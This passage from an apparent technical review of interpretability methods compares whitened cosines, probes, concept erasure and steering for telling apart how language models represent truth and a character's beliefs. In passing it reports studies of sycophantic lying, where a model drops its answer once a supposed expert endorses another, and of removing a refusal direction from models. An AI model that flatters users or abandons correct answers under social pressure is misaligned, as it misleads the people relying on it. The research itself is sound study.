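An R² of 0.98 sounds as though geometry alone can forecast how a probe will perform on new data. The theorem suggests a less surprising reading. For classes of equal size, the correlation between a probe's score and the label is s/√(4 + s²). For the reference probe, it is z/√(4 + z²). Dividing the first by the second gives exactly the formula in the theorem, so

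Mahalanobis cosine = (correlation of the transferred probe's score with the label) / (correlation of the reference probe's score with the label)

In the example of Anna's belief, this ratio is 0.67/0.92. When the reference probe separates its classes almost perfectly, the denominator is nearly 1, so the Mahalanobis cosine nearly equals the correlation between the transferred probe's score and the target labels. AUROC also measures how well that score matches the same kind of labels, so the two should agree.

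Ying and colleagues' data fit this description. Their z is above 20 for every dataset, so the denominator is at least 0.995. These high values probably also reflect overfitting, because the researchers computed them from at most about 2,000 training examples, in models with 3,584 to 8,192 dimensions. With so few examples, the reference probe can reproduce the training labels even if it is much less reliable on new examples.

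The test is still fair in one respect, because the AUROC comes from the half of the data that the reference probe did not use. But to fit the reference probe, the researcher needs labeled examples from the target dataset, and could use those same examples to measure the transferred probe's AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and suggest that future work could find the reference direction with unsupervised methods.

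The high R² is therefore good evidence against the ordinary cosine, which failed to track transfer on the same data, but weak evidence that the Mahalanobis cosine provides information beyond a transfer test. The practical advantage of the Mahalanobis cosine is that estimating the covariance requires no labels, so a researcher who already has a truth probe and a belief probe can compare their scores on unlabeled stories.

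### The causal inner product

Another use of whitening starts from the words a model can produce. Park and colleagues showed that training leaves the coordinates of the final layer undetermined, and they propose choosing coordinates in which causally separable concepts, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. They call an inner product that makes such concepts perpendicular a causal inner product.

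Their concept vectors come from the model's vectors for possible next tokens, called unembedding vectors. The vector for gender is the average of differences such as "queen" minus "king". Finding a suitable inner product by checking thousands of concepts would be impractical, so they make an assumption about the vocabulary. If we draw a word at random and learn that it is French, this tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of inner products and choose the simplest member:

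⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here γ is the unembedding vector of a random token. This is the case k = 1 again, but with the vocabulary in place of a set of texts.

Park and colleagues tested the causal inner product with 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. Most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as different verb endings or pairs of languages, had larger inner products. The ordinary cosine gave similar results in this model, although it wrongly made the contrast between common and rare words appear similar to many other concepts. In Gemma 2B, the causal inner product still reflected the meaning of the concepts, but the ordinary cosine did not.

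*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides some independent support for whitening. It reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors learned features with no coherent meaning, unlike one trained on whitened vectors. The evidence consists of examples, and it concerns training rather than the interpretation of angles.

The main objection is that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had extended the theory to categories such as animals and mammals, and found the right angles that it predicts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis with three changes:

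- It replaces the animals with emotions. Words for joy appeared unrelated to sadness, although one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine.
- It uses five nonsense categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These were also nearly perpendicular.
- It replaces the trained unembedding vectors with random ones, and finds the same geometry.

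The results for the nonsense categories and the random vectors are the most damaging, because the angles had no concept to reflect in the first case and no training in the second. The emotion results are less clear, because the same context can make words for both joy and sadness more likely.

The explanation is partly geometric. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented grouping of tokens would then satisfy the theory. Real vocabularies have many more tokens than the model has dimensions, but whitening still gives the vectors equal variance in every direction, which raises their effective dimension to its maximum, the model's dimension d. The typical cosine between unrelated vectors falls to about 1/√d, the lowest value that the formula for random vectors allows. We should therefore expect a whitened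 cosine near 0 between two vocabulary concepts by default. The larger values between related concepts, such as the language pairs, are more informative.

A later version of Park and colleagues' work on categories includes a control that addresses part of this. They estimated a vector for each category from some of its words and checked whether it also picked out the category's remaining words. It did with the original unembedding vectors, but not after they shuffled the vectors among the words. This shows that members of a category share a direction, but not that the right angles between categories are meaningful, which the control doesn't test.

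Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested the causal inner product on a practical task. They tried to convert a concept's vector in one language into its vector in another, using a rotation that aligns the two languages. They compared rotation alone with rotation after whitening, using either the real covariance matrix or a fake one that assigned the real variances to random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening was better than no whitening in 50.3% of cases, and fake whitening was better in 51.0%. The difference between real and fake whitening was not significant (p = 0.95), so they detected no benefit from using the real directions.

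Park and colleagues also found that concept directions in the activations tend to have small components along the directions in which unembedding vectors vary most, while the corresponding differences between unembedding vectors tend to have large ones. This is a reason not to use the vocabulary's covariance to compare probes fitted to activations. The paper leaves intermediate layers, where most researchers fit their probes, to future work.

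Some of the same researchers have since proposed a different geometry. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that the natural geometry of a model's representations should reflect how the model uses them to produce its output. Information geometry measures the distance between two nearby activations by how much their predicted probabilities differ. For softmax, the matrix that defines this distance is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by each token's probability. This matrix changes with the context, so no single whitening matrix can represent it everywhere.

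### Choosing and estimating the covariance

The Mahalanobis cosine is a property of two probes and a set of texts. The two probes for Anna's belief can have quite different values depending on which claims we use:

| Activations used for Σ | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|
| Second researcher's stories | 0.73 |
| Equal mixture of both researchers' stories | 0.69 |
| The same mixture, but only claims that Anna believes | 0.26 |
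| Imaginary data with equal variance in every direction | −0.6 |

Belief does not vary in the third row, so only the distractors and other noise affect the scores. The probes respond to these differently, and their agreement about belief no longer contributes to the correlation. Testing whether two probes agree about a concept requires texts in which the concept varies.

To test whether truth and belief probes detect different things, we need texts in which the two labels vary independently. Even two perfect probes, one for each concept, would have a Mahalanobis cosine of about 0.8 on ordinary stories where the labels agree 90% of the time, compared with 0 in a crossed design.

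A researcher who has the fitted weights can run the probes on the chosen texts and compute the correlation between the two probes' scores, without estimating a covariance matrix with millions of entries. With 200 independent texts, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, however many dimensions the model has.

The correlation between the two probes' scores should be measured on texts that neither probe was fitted to. An overfitted probe's scores nearly reproduce the labels of its own training examples, so on those examples the correlation between two such probes' scores approaches the correlation between their labels. If truth and belief agree in 90% of the training stories, the correlation between the scores could be about 0.8 even if the activations contained no information about either concept.

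Whitening mean differences is harder because it requires inverting the covariance, which magnifies noise when there are fewer examples than dimensions. *Isotropy Matters* (2024), which uses whitening to improve code search, limits this noise by adding a small constant to the variance along every principal axis. Another common method, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix and chooses the proportions from the data. Park and colleagues used it for their categories, some of which had only about 50 words.

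With shrinkage, the result again depends on a choice, here the size of the added constant. For truth and belief in the two-dimensional example, the whitened cosine of the mean differences is 0.77 with no added constant, 0.51 with a constant of 0.15 and 0.20 with a constant of 1. As the constant grows, the whitened cosine approaches the ordinary cosine of the mean differences, which is 0 here.

The Mahalanobis cosine between fitted weights is less sensitive because it multiplies by the covariance without inverting it, so directions with an estimated variance near zero contribute almost nothing. Ying and colleagues found that Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage changed R² by no more than about 0.001.

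Keeping only the variance of each number and ignoring the covariances does not work. With this diagonal estimate, R² in Ying and colleagues' truthfulness tests on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.98 to 0.44, the same as for the ordinary cosine. On the language tasks, it fell from 0.94 to 0.002. In the two-dimensional example, the scores with weights (1, 2) have a variance of 0.42 within each class, but the diagonal estimate gives 1.62 because it leaves out the way the noise in the two numbers cancels. Standardizing each number before comparing weights has the same effect as the diagonal estimate, so it is not a substitute for whitening.

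## What evidence would show that two social concepts are represented separately?

A cosine, whitened or not, describes only the two fitted vectors. More direct tests check whether a probe for one concept responds to the other, whether one concept remains after the other is removed, and whether an intervention can change one without changing the other. The main studies of social concepts in language models rely more on these tests than on cosines, but the results often support a narrower claim than the researchers make.

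### Probing a character's belief and the facts

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) gives Mistral 7B short stories, each followed by a claim. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version comes with two claims, that the pitcher contains almond milk and that it contains oat milk, so every combination of true or false with believed or not believed by Noor occurs once.

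The researchers fitted a truth probe and a belief probe to each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The truth probes were accurate on many heads. Most belief probes did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. With crossed labels, a probe that read only the facts would be right about Noor's belief half the time, so the higher accuracy is good evidence that her belief is readable from those heads.

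The evidence about truth is weaker than it looks because the swap happens in both versions. The claim about almond milk is therefore always the true one, and a probe could succeed by matching the claim to the latest change in the story. That shortcut fails for Noor's belief, because whether she believes the claim also depends on whether she saw the swap.

None of this evidence depends on cosine similarity, which Zhu and colleagues used only to compare directions for the same label across different reasoning tasks. To test whether the directions affect the model's answers, they added probe weights to the activations of the most informative heads and asked the model what the character believes. The table gives Mistral's accuracy when the character's belief is true, when it is false, and on both versions of the same story.

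| Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Toward "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Toward "believed but false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Adding the belief weights had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts may have overpowered the change. The weights may also have been a poor choice for steering, since Garg and colleagues prove that the vector used to read a feature can be almost perpendicular to the one that represents it.

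The direction that worked best combines the two concepts by design, so its success does not show that belief can change while truth stays fixed. In a DeepSeek model, the same kind of intervention raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The share of questions answered correctly in both versions went from 37% to 38%. This pattern looks more like a general shift toward answers that contradict the facts than better tracking of belief.

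The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the probe results to mean that the model represents the two perspectives separately. It also reports that representations of other people's beliefs vary with irrelevant details of the prompt, while those of the facts are fairly stable. A belief probe that works with one wording may therefore fail with another.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* applies a similar method to models that process video. In its stories, a yellow figure enters a room and either leaves the door open or closes it, which determines whether it can see a white figure move elsewhere. The paper argues for separate perspectives without using cosine similarity, relying instead on probe accuracy, plots in which the four combinations of labels form distinct clusters, and gains from steering.

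The choice of examples weakens this evidence. For false beliefs, the positive examples use video of what the yellow figure could see, while the negative ones use video of everything that happened, so a probe could score well by detecting which video the model received, without any inference about belief.

The steering gains are also hard to interpret. In Qwen2-VL, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 60.4% on true beliefs and stayed near 97% on false ones. At those accuracies, the model must have got both versions right for at least 57.8% of stories, but the reported share is 31.2%, so the figures probably come from different steering settings.

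### Theory of mind and claims about minds

In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked whether safety training that discourages a chatbot from claiming to be conscious also weakens its theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and want.

One study offers mostly behavioral evidence. Researchers removed a direction associated with refusing harmful requests from three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models then rated their own consciousness, agency and similar traits about 2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but their accuracy on three tests of theory of mind did not change significantly.

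The tests were too imprecise to rule out a moderate change. On one test, the estimated loss was 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 9.1 to a gain of 0.8. For Llama 3 8B alone, the estimated loss on another test was 8.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 21 to a gain of 4.

The dissociation is also only in one direction, with the removal of refusal changing self-descriptions without impairing theory of mind. This could happen if refusal training mainly affected which claims a model makes about itself. The case for separate mechanisms would be stronger if another intervention impaired theory of mind without changing self-descriptions.

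The cosines come from Llama 3 8B. Kim and colleagues computed three differences of means:

- refusing a harmful request minus complying with it
- affirming that something has a mind minus denying it
- correct minus incorrect answers about characters' mental states

Kim and colleagues compared the vectors for mind attribution and theory of mind with the vector for refusal, both in the base model and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Averaged over layers, the cosine with refusal fell by 0.167 for mind attribution and rose by 0.001 for theory of mind. They treat this as mechanistic evidence that mind attribution and theory of mind are dissociable.

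But they do not report the cosine between mind attribution and theory of mind, and cosines with a third vector barely constrain it. In the last layer of the trained model, mind attribution is 122 degrees from refusal and theory of mind is 77 degrees from it, so the angle between mind attribution and theory of mind could be anything from 45 to 161 degrees (cosines from 0.71 to −0.95).

The vectors may also measure something other than the concepts they are named after. The mind attribution vector comes from questions about robots, animals, oceans and chatbots in general, not from what the model claims about itself. The theory of mind vector may partly reflect whether an answer is correct, whatever the question is about. The significance test also treats the 32 layers as independent, although each layer builds on the one before.

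A control supports part of the interpretation. When the researchers replaced mental traits with physical ones, such as a robot's durability, the cosine with refusal did not shift significantly. Safety training therefore seems to change how mind attribution relates to refusal, but these cosines don't show whether mind attribution shares a representation with theory of mind.

### Reading one concept with the other held fixed

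A crossed design, in which truth and Anna's belief vary independently, allows a simple first test. The researcher fits a belief probe on true claims only, then tests it on new true claims and on false ones. The researcher also fits a truth probe in the same way, with belief held fixed. The table gives the AUROC that a belief probe would ideally reach in three hypothetical models.

| Belief probe | Model encodes only truth | Model encodes truth and belief | Model encodes truth and whether Anna is right |
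|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted and tested on all claims | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fitted on true claims, tested on true claims | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted on true claims, tested on false claims | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows how a probe can appear to track Anna's beliefs when it tracks whether she is right. Among true claims, she is right exactly when she believes the claim, so being right can stand in for belief. Among false claims, she is right when she does not believe the claim, so the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. Fitting a new probe within each group would give an AUROC of 1 both times and hide the problem, so the test needs a single probe that is used on both groups without refitting.

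The two concepts can be somewhat correlated in the training data. In Mueller and colleagues' generated sentences, probes recovered each concept about equally well until that correlation exceeded 0.5. Stories in which truth and belief agree 90% of the time have a correlation of 0.8, well above that threshold.

If a belief probe passes, we can read Anna's belief without relying on truth, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also depend on a shortcut, such as which place the story mentions last. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, guard against shortcuts by randomizing the order of clauses and mentioning two possible answers in each story. When they asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one character thinks another believes about an object's color, it was right 94% of the time if the story mentioned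 only one color and 28% if it mentioned two.

### Transfer tables and joint probes

A researcher with several datasets can test every probe on every dataset and arrange the AUROCs in a table. On crossed data, a truth probe should score high on truth labels and near 0.5 on belief labels, and a belief probe should do the reverse. The table should show transfer in both directions, because a probe for one concept may transfer to a second concept even when the second concept's probe doesn't transfer to the first.

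A probe can transfer well between two separately represented concepts if their labels agree in the test data. It can also transfer poorly when the concepts share a representation, because it may rely on cues found only in its own dataset or may never have learned to cancel the distractors in the other one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* provides a good example of poor transfer being misleading.

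In Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted to five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) each transferred well to the other four. A dataset of sycophantic lies came from asking the model science questions, then asking again after a supposed expert had endorsed an answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the endorsed one. The truth probes scored only about 0.55 on this dataset, barely above chance, which could suggest that the model represents sycophantic lying separately from other falsehoods.

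However, a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. So there is a shared direction that detects sycophantic lies along with other falsehoods, even though the probes for individual kinds of truth had transferred poorly and had not recovered it.

A joint probe has the opposite weakness, because it can succeed even when two concepts are represented separately. Suppose x₁ tracks truth and x₂ tracks belief. If only truth varies in one dataset and only belief varies in another, a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both datasets perfectly by adding two unrelated signals. The researchers acknowledge that their general direction may be a combination of this kind.

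Another of their datasets suggests that the joint probe detects more than factual truth. Its prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the instruction and counts as a lie. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, as we would expect if it had partly learned truth with the sign reversed. The joint probe worked on both this dataset and the ordinary ones. It could not have done so using only a signal for factual truth that was the same in every context, because that signal would have to move the score in opposite directions on the two kinds of dataset.

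A joint probe for truth and belief can succeed on some datasets by adding separate directions for the two concepts. A crossed dataset, in which all four combinations of the labels are equally common, prevents this. When a claim is true but Anna doesn't believe it, the probe's single yes-or-no decision can match only one of the labels. The labels disagree in half the examples, so the probe's accuracy, averaged over both labels, cannot exceed 75%. If it does better on another pair of datasets, the labels may agree there, or each dataset may vary only one concept.

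Transfer can also depend on how the researcher fits the probes. The truthfulness study compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.62 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.74 in the base model. The researchers conclude that chat training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. In two Qwen models, though, the corresponding drop in alignment appeared only when the researchers made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger.

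### Erasing one concept and retesting the other

Linear erasure removes everything that a linear probe could use to read one concept, so that a researcher can check whether the other is still readable. Belrose and colleagues introduced a widely used method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), in 2023. For a concept with two values, it computes the discriminant's score for each activation and subtracts the matching amount of the difference of means δ:

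x′ = x − δ (w·(x − μ)) / (w·δ)

Here μ is the average activation and w is Σ⁻¹δ. The subtraction makes the two class means equal, which leaves no class information that a linear probe can use. Of the linear methods that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

In Haufe and colleagues' two-dimensional example, δ is (3, 0), w is (1, 2) and μ is zero, so LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (−2x₂, x₂). It leaves the second number unchanged and replaces the first with the value predicted from the second.

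To apply the test to Anna, a researcher would erase truth, fit a new belief probe and measure its AUROC on new claims. If the truth and belief labels are correlated, erasing truth also removes some information about belief, and the resulting drop in AUROC could be mistaken for evidence of a shared representation.

With crossed labels, we are more likely to make the opposite error and mistake one concept for two. LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ_truth from δ_belief, so it makes belief completely unreadable only if the two vectors are parallel. If their directions differ even slightly, some information about belief survives, and we have seen that changes in the texts can produce such a difference even for a single concept.

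The truthfulness study shows that related concepts can easily pass an erasure test for separateness. After the researchers erased one kind of truth, new probes for that kind performed at chance, but probes for the other kinds remained essentially perfect on their own data. Definitional and empirical truth would therefore count as separate, even though the definitional probe transferred almost perfectly to empirical facts before the erasure.

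Testing how probes transferred after erasure was more informative. When the researchers erased one kind of truth, some probes still worked on certain kinds but failed on others, and the pattern depended on which kind they erased. They conclude that kinds of truth share partly overlapping sets of directions, with most directions common to three to six of their datasets. However, the method behind this estimate penalizes the total number of dimensions, which favors shared directions over dataset-specific ones.

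The test on Anna's belief would be more useful with a control. The researcher could estimate the truth direction from one set of stories, erase it from another set, and check how well a new probe can still read truth there. If truth is still about as readable as belief after this erasure, then being able to read belief is little evidence that it is represented separately. Even if linear probes can no longer read either one, a nonlinear probe or a later layer of the model may still recover them.

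### Steering one concept and measuring the other

Steering tests whether two concepts can be changed separately. A researcher could push the activations along the belief direction and ask both where Anna's keys are and where she thinks they are, then repeat this with the truth direction. If each push changes only the matching answer, the researcher can control the concepts separately.

If adding a vector to the model's activations has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because the vector may have been too small or later layers may not use its direction. A very large vector can change the answers about both concepts by disrupting the model. Random vectors of the same length provide a baseline, and testing several lengths helps distinguish a specific effect from general disruption.

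In steering experiments, Mueller and colleagues often changed unrelated concepts along with the intended one, which is the clearest evidence that separately readable concepts may fail this test. They had expected selective steering because of good scores on standard measures of disentanglement.

Their low selectivity scores can make the side effects seem larger than they are, because the denominator adds up the effects on every value of the other concepts. For a subject area such as science, the other concepts have seven values: two for voice, two for tense and three for sentiment. A selectivity of 0.45 therefore means that the average side effect is about a third as large as the intended effect. Side effects of that size would still be a serious problem for a claim that belief can be changed without changing truth. The best features scored much higher, above 1 in a few cases.

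The geometry of two directions is not enough to show whether the concepts are represented separately, because orthogonal directions need not be independent under intervention, as *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found. Geometry is still relevant, however. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which each activation is a combination of feature vectors. In its numerical example, reducing the overlap between those vectors brought the model's output after an intervention closer to the correct one. This result concerns the vectors that represent features, not the weights used to read them.

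Evidence that two concepts are represented separately is more convincing when it combines geometry with interventions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses differences of means to compare sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. The three had distinct directions, and the researchers could steer each behavior without disrupting the others. They also tested the effect of removing subspaces from the activations. Without these interventions, the distinct directions would show only that the differences of means were not parallel.

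The truthfulness study also used steering, and found that a direction can be used to detect a concept across many datasets without being useful for controlling it. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average (about +5% in the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one), while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about −7%).

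The researchers suggest that the general direction may combine several specific ones without itself affecting the output. The questions may also explain the result, since they test only factual knowledge and the general direction partly reflects sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more. All these directions were also probe weights, which often work poorly for steering.

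### Where in the model the separation appears

Steele and colleagues carried out the most thorough interventions on belief and reality. In their stories, for example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the actual color. The researchers searched for small subspaces where copying only that part of the activations from one run into another changes the answer predictably.

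At the token that names the color, a subspace that controlled answers about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its original effect in the three main models. The model seems to store the color the same way at this token whether it is the believed color or the real one. Yet in one Qwen model, a linear probe at the same token could tell the two cases apart with 100% accuracy. The distinction it detected was not in the part of the activations that controlled the answer.

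The separation appeared at the last token of the question. Steele and colleagues took a small component from a sentence about someone's belief, which involved a different object and color, and copied it into a question about a cup that the model would normally answer with the cup's real color. The answer changed to the color Anna believed the cup to be, and never to the color in the other sentence. A second component, taken from a sentence about reality, switched answers from the believed color to the real one, and both components worked in every case.

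Each component recovered at most 28% of the effect when the researchers used it for the other's task, just under the 30% limit they had set before repeating the test in two other model families. In ordinary runs of OLMo-2 7B, removing the belief component cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing the reality component or a random one had almost no effect.

The two components were also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.19 to 0.28 between their closest directions. They still overlap more than expected by chance, since the closest directions of two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine below 0.1. The interventions show that this overlap has a limited effect on the answers, which the angle alone could not show.

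These experiments used short template sentences and models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and one secondary control failed in the Qwen models. The results may not extend to longer stories in which a model has to infer beliefs from many events. They do show that whether two concepts appear separate can depend on where a researcher intervenes. Belief and reality appear to share a representation at the color token, but the model uses separate components to select between them at the end of the question.
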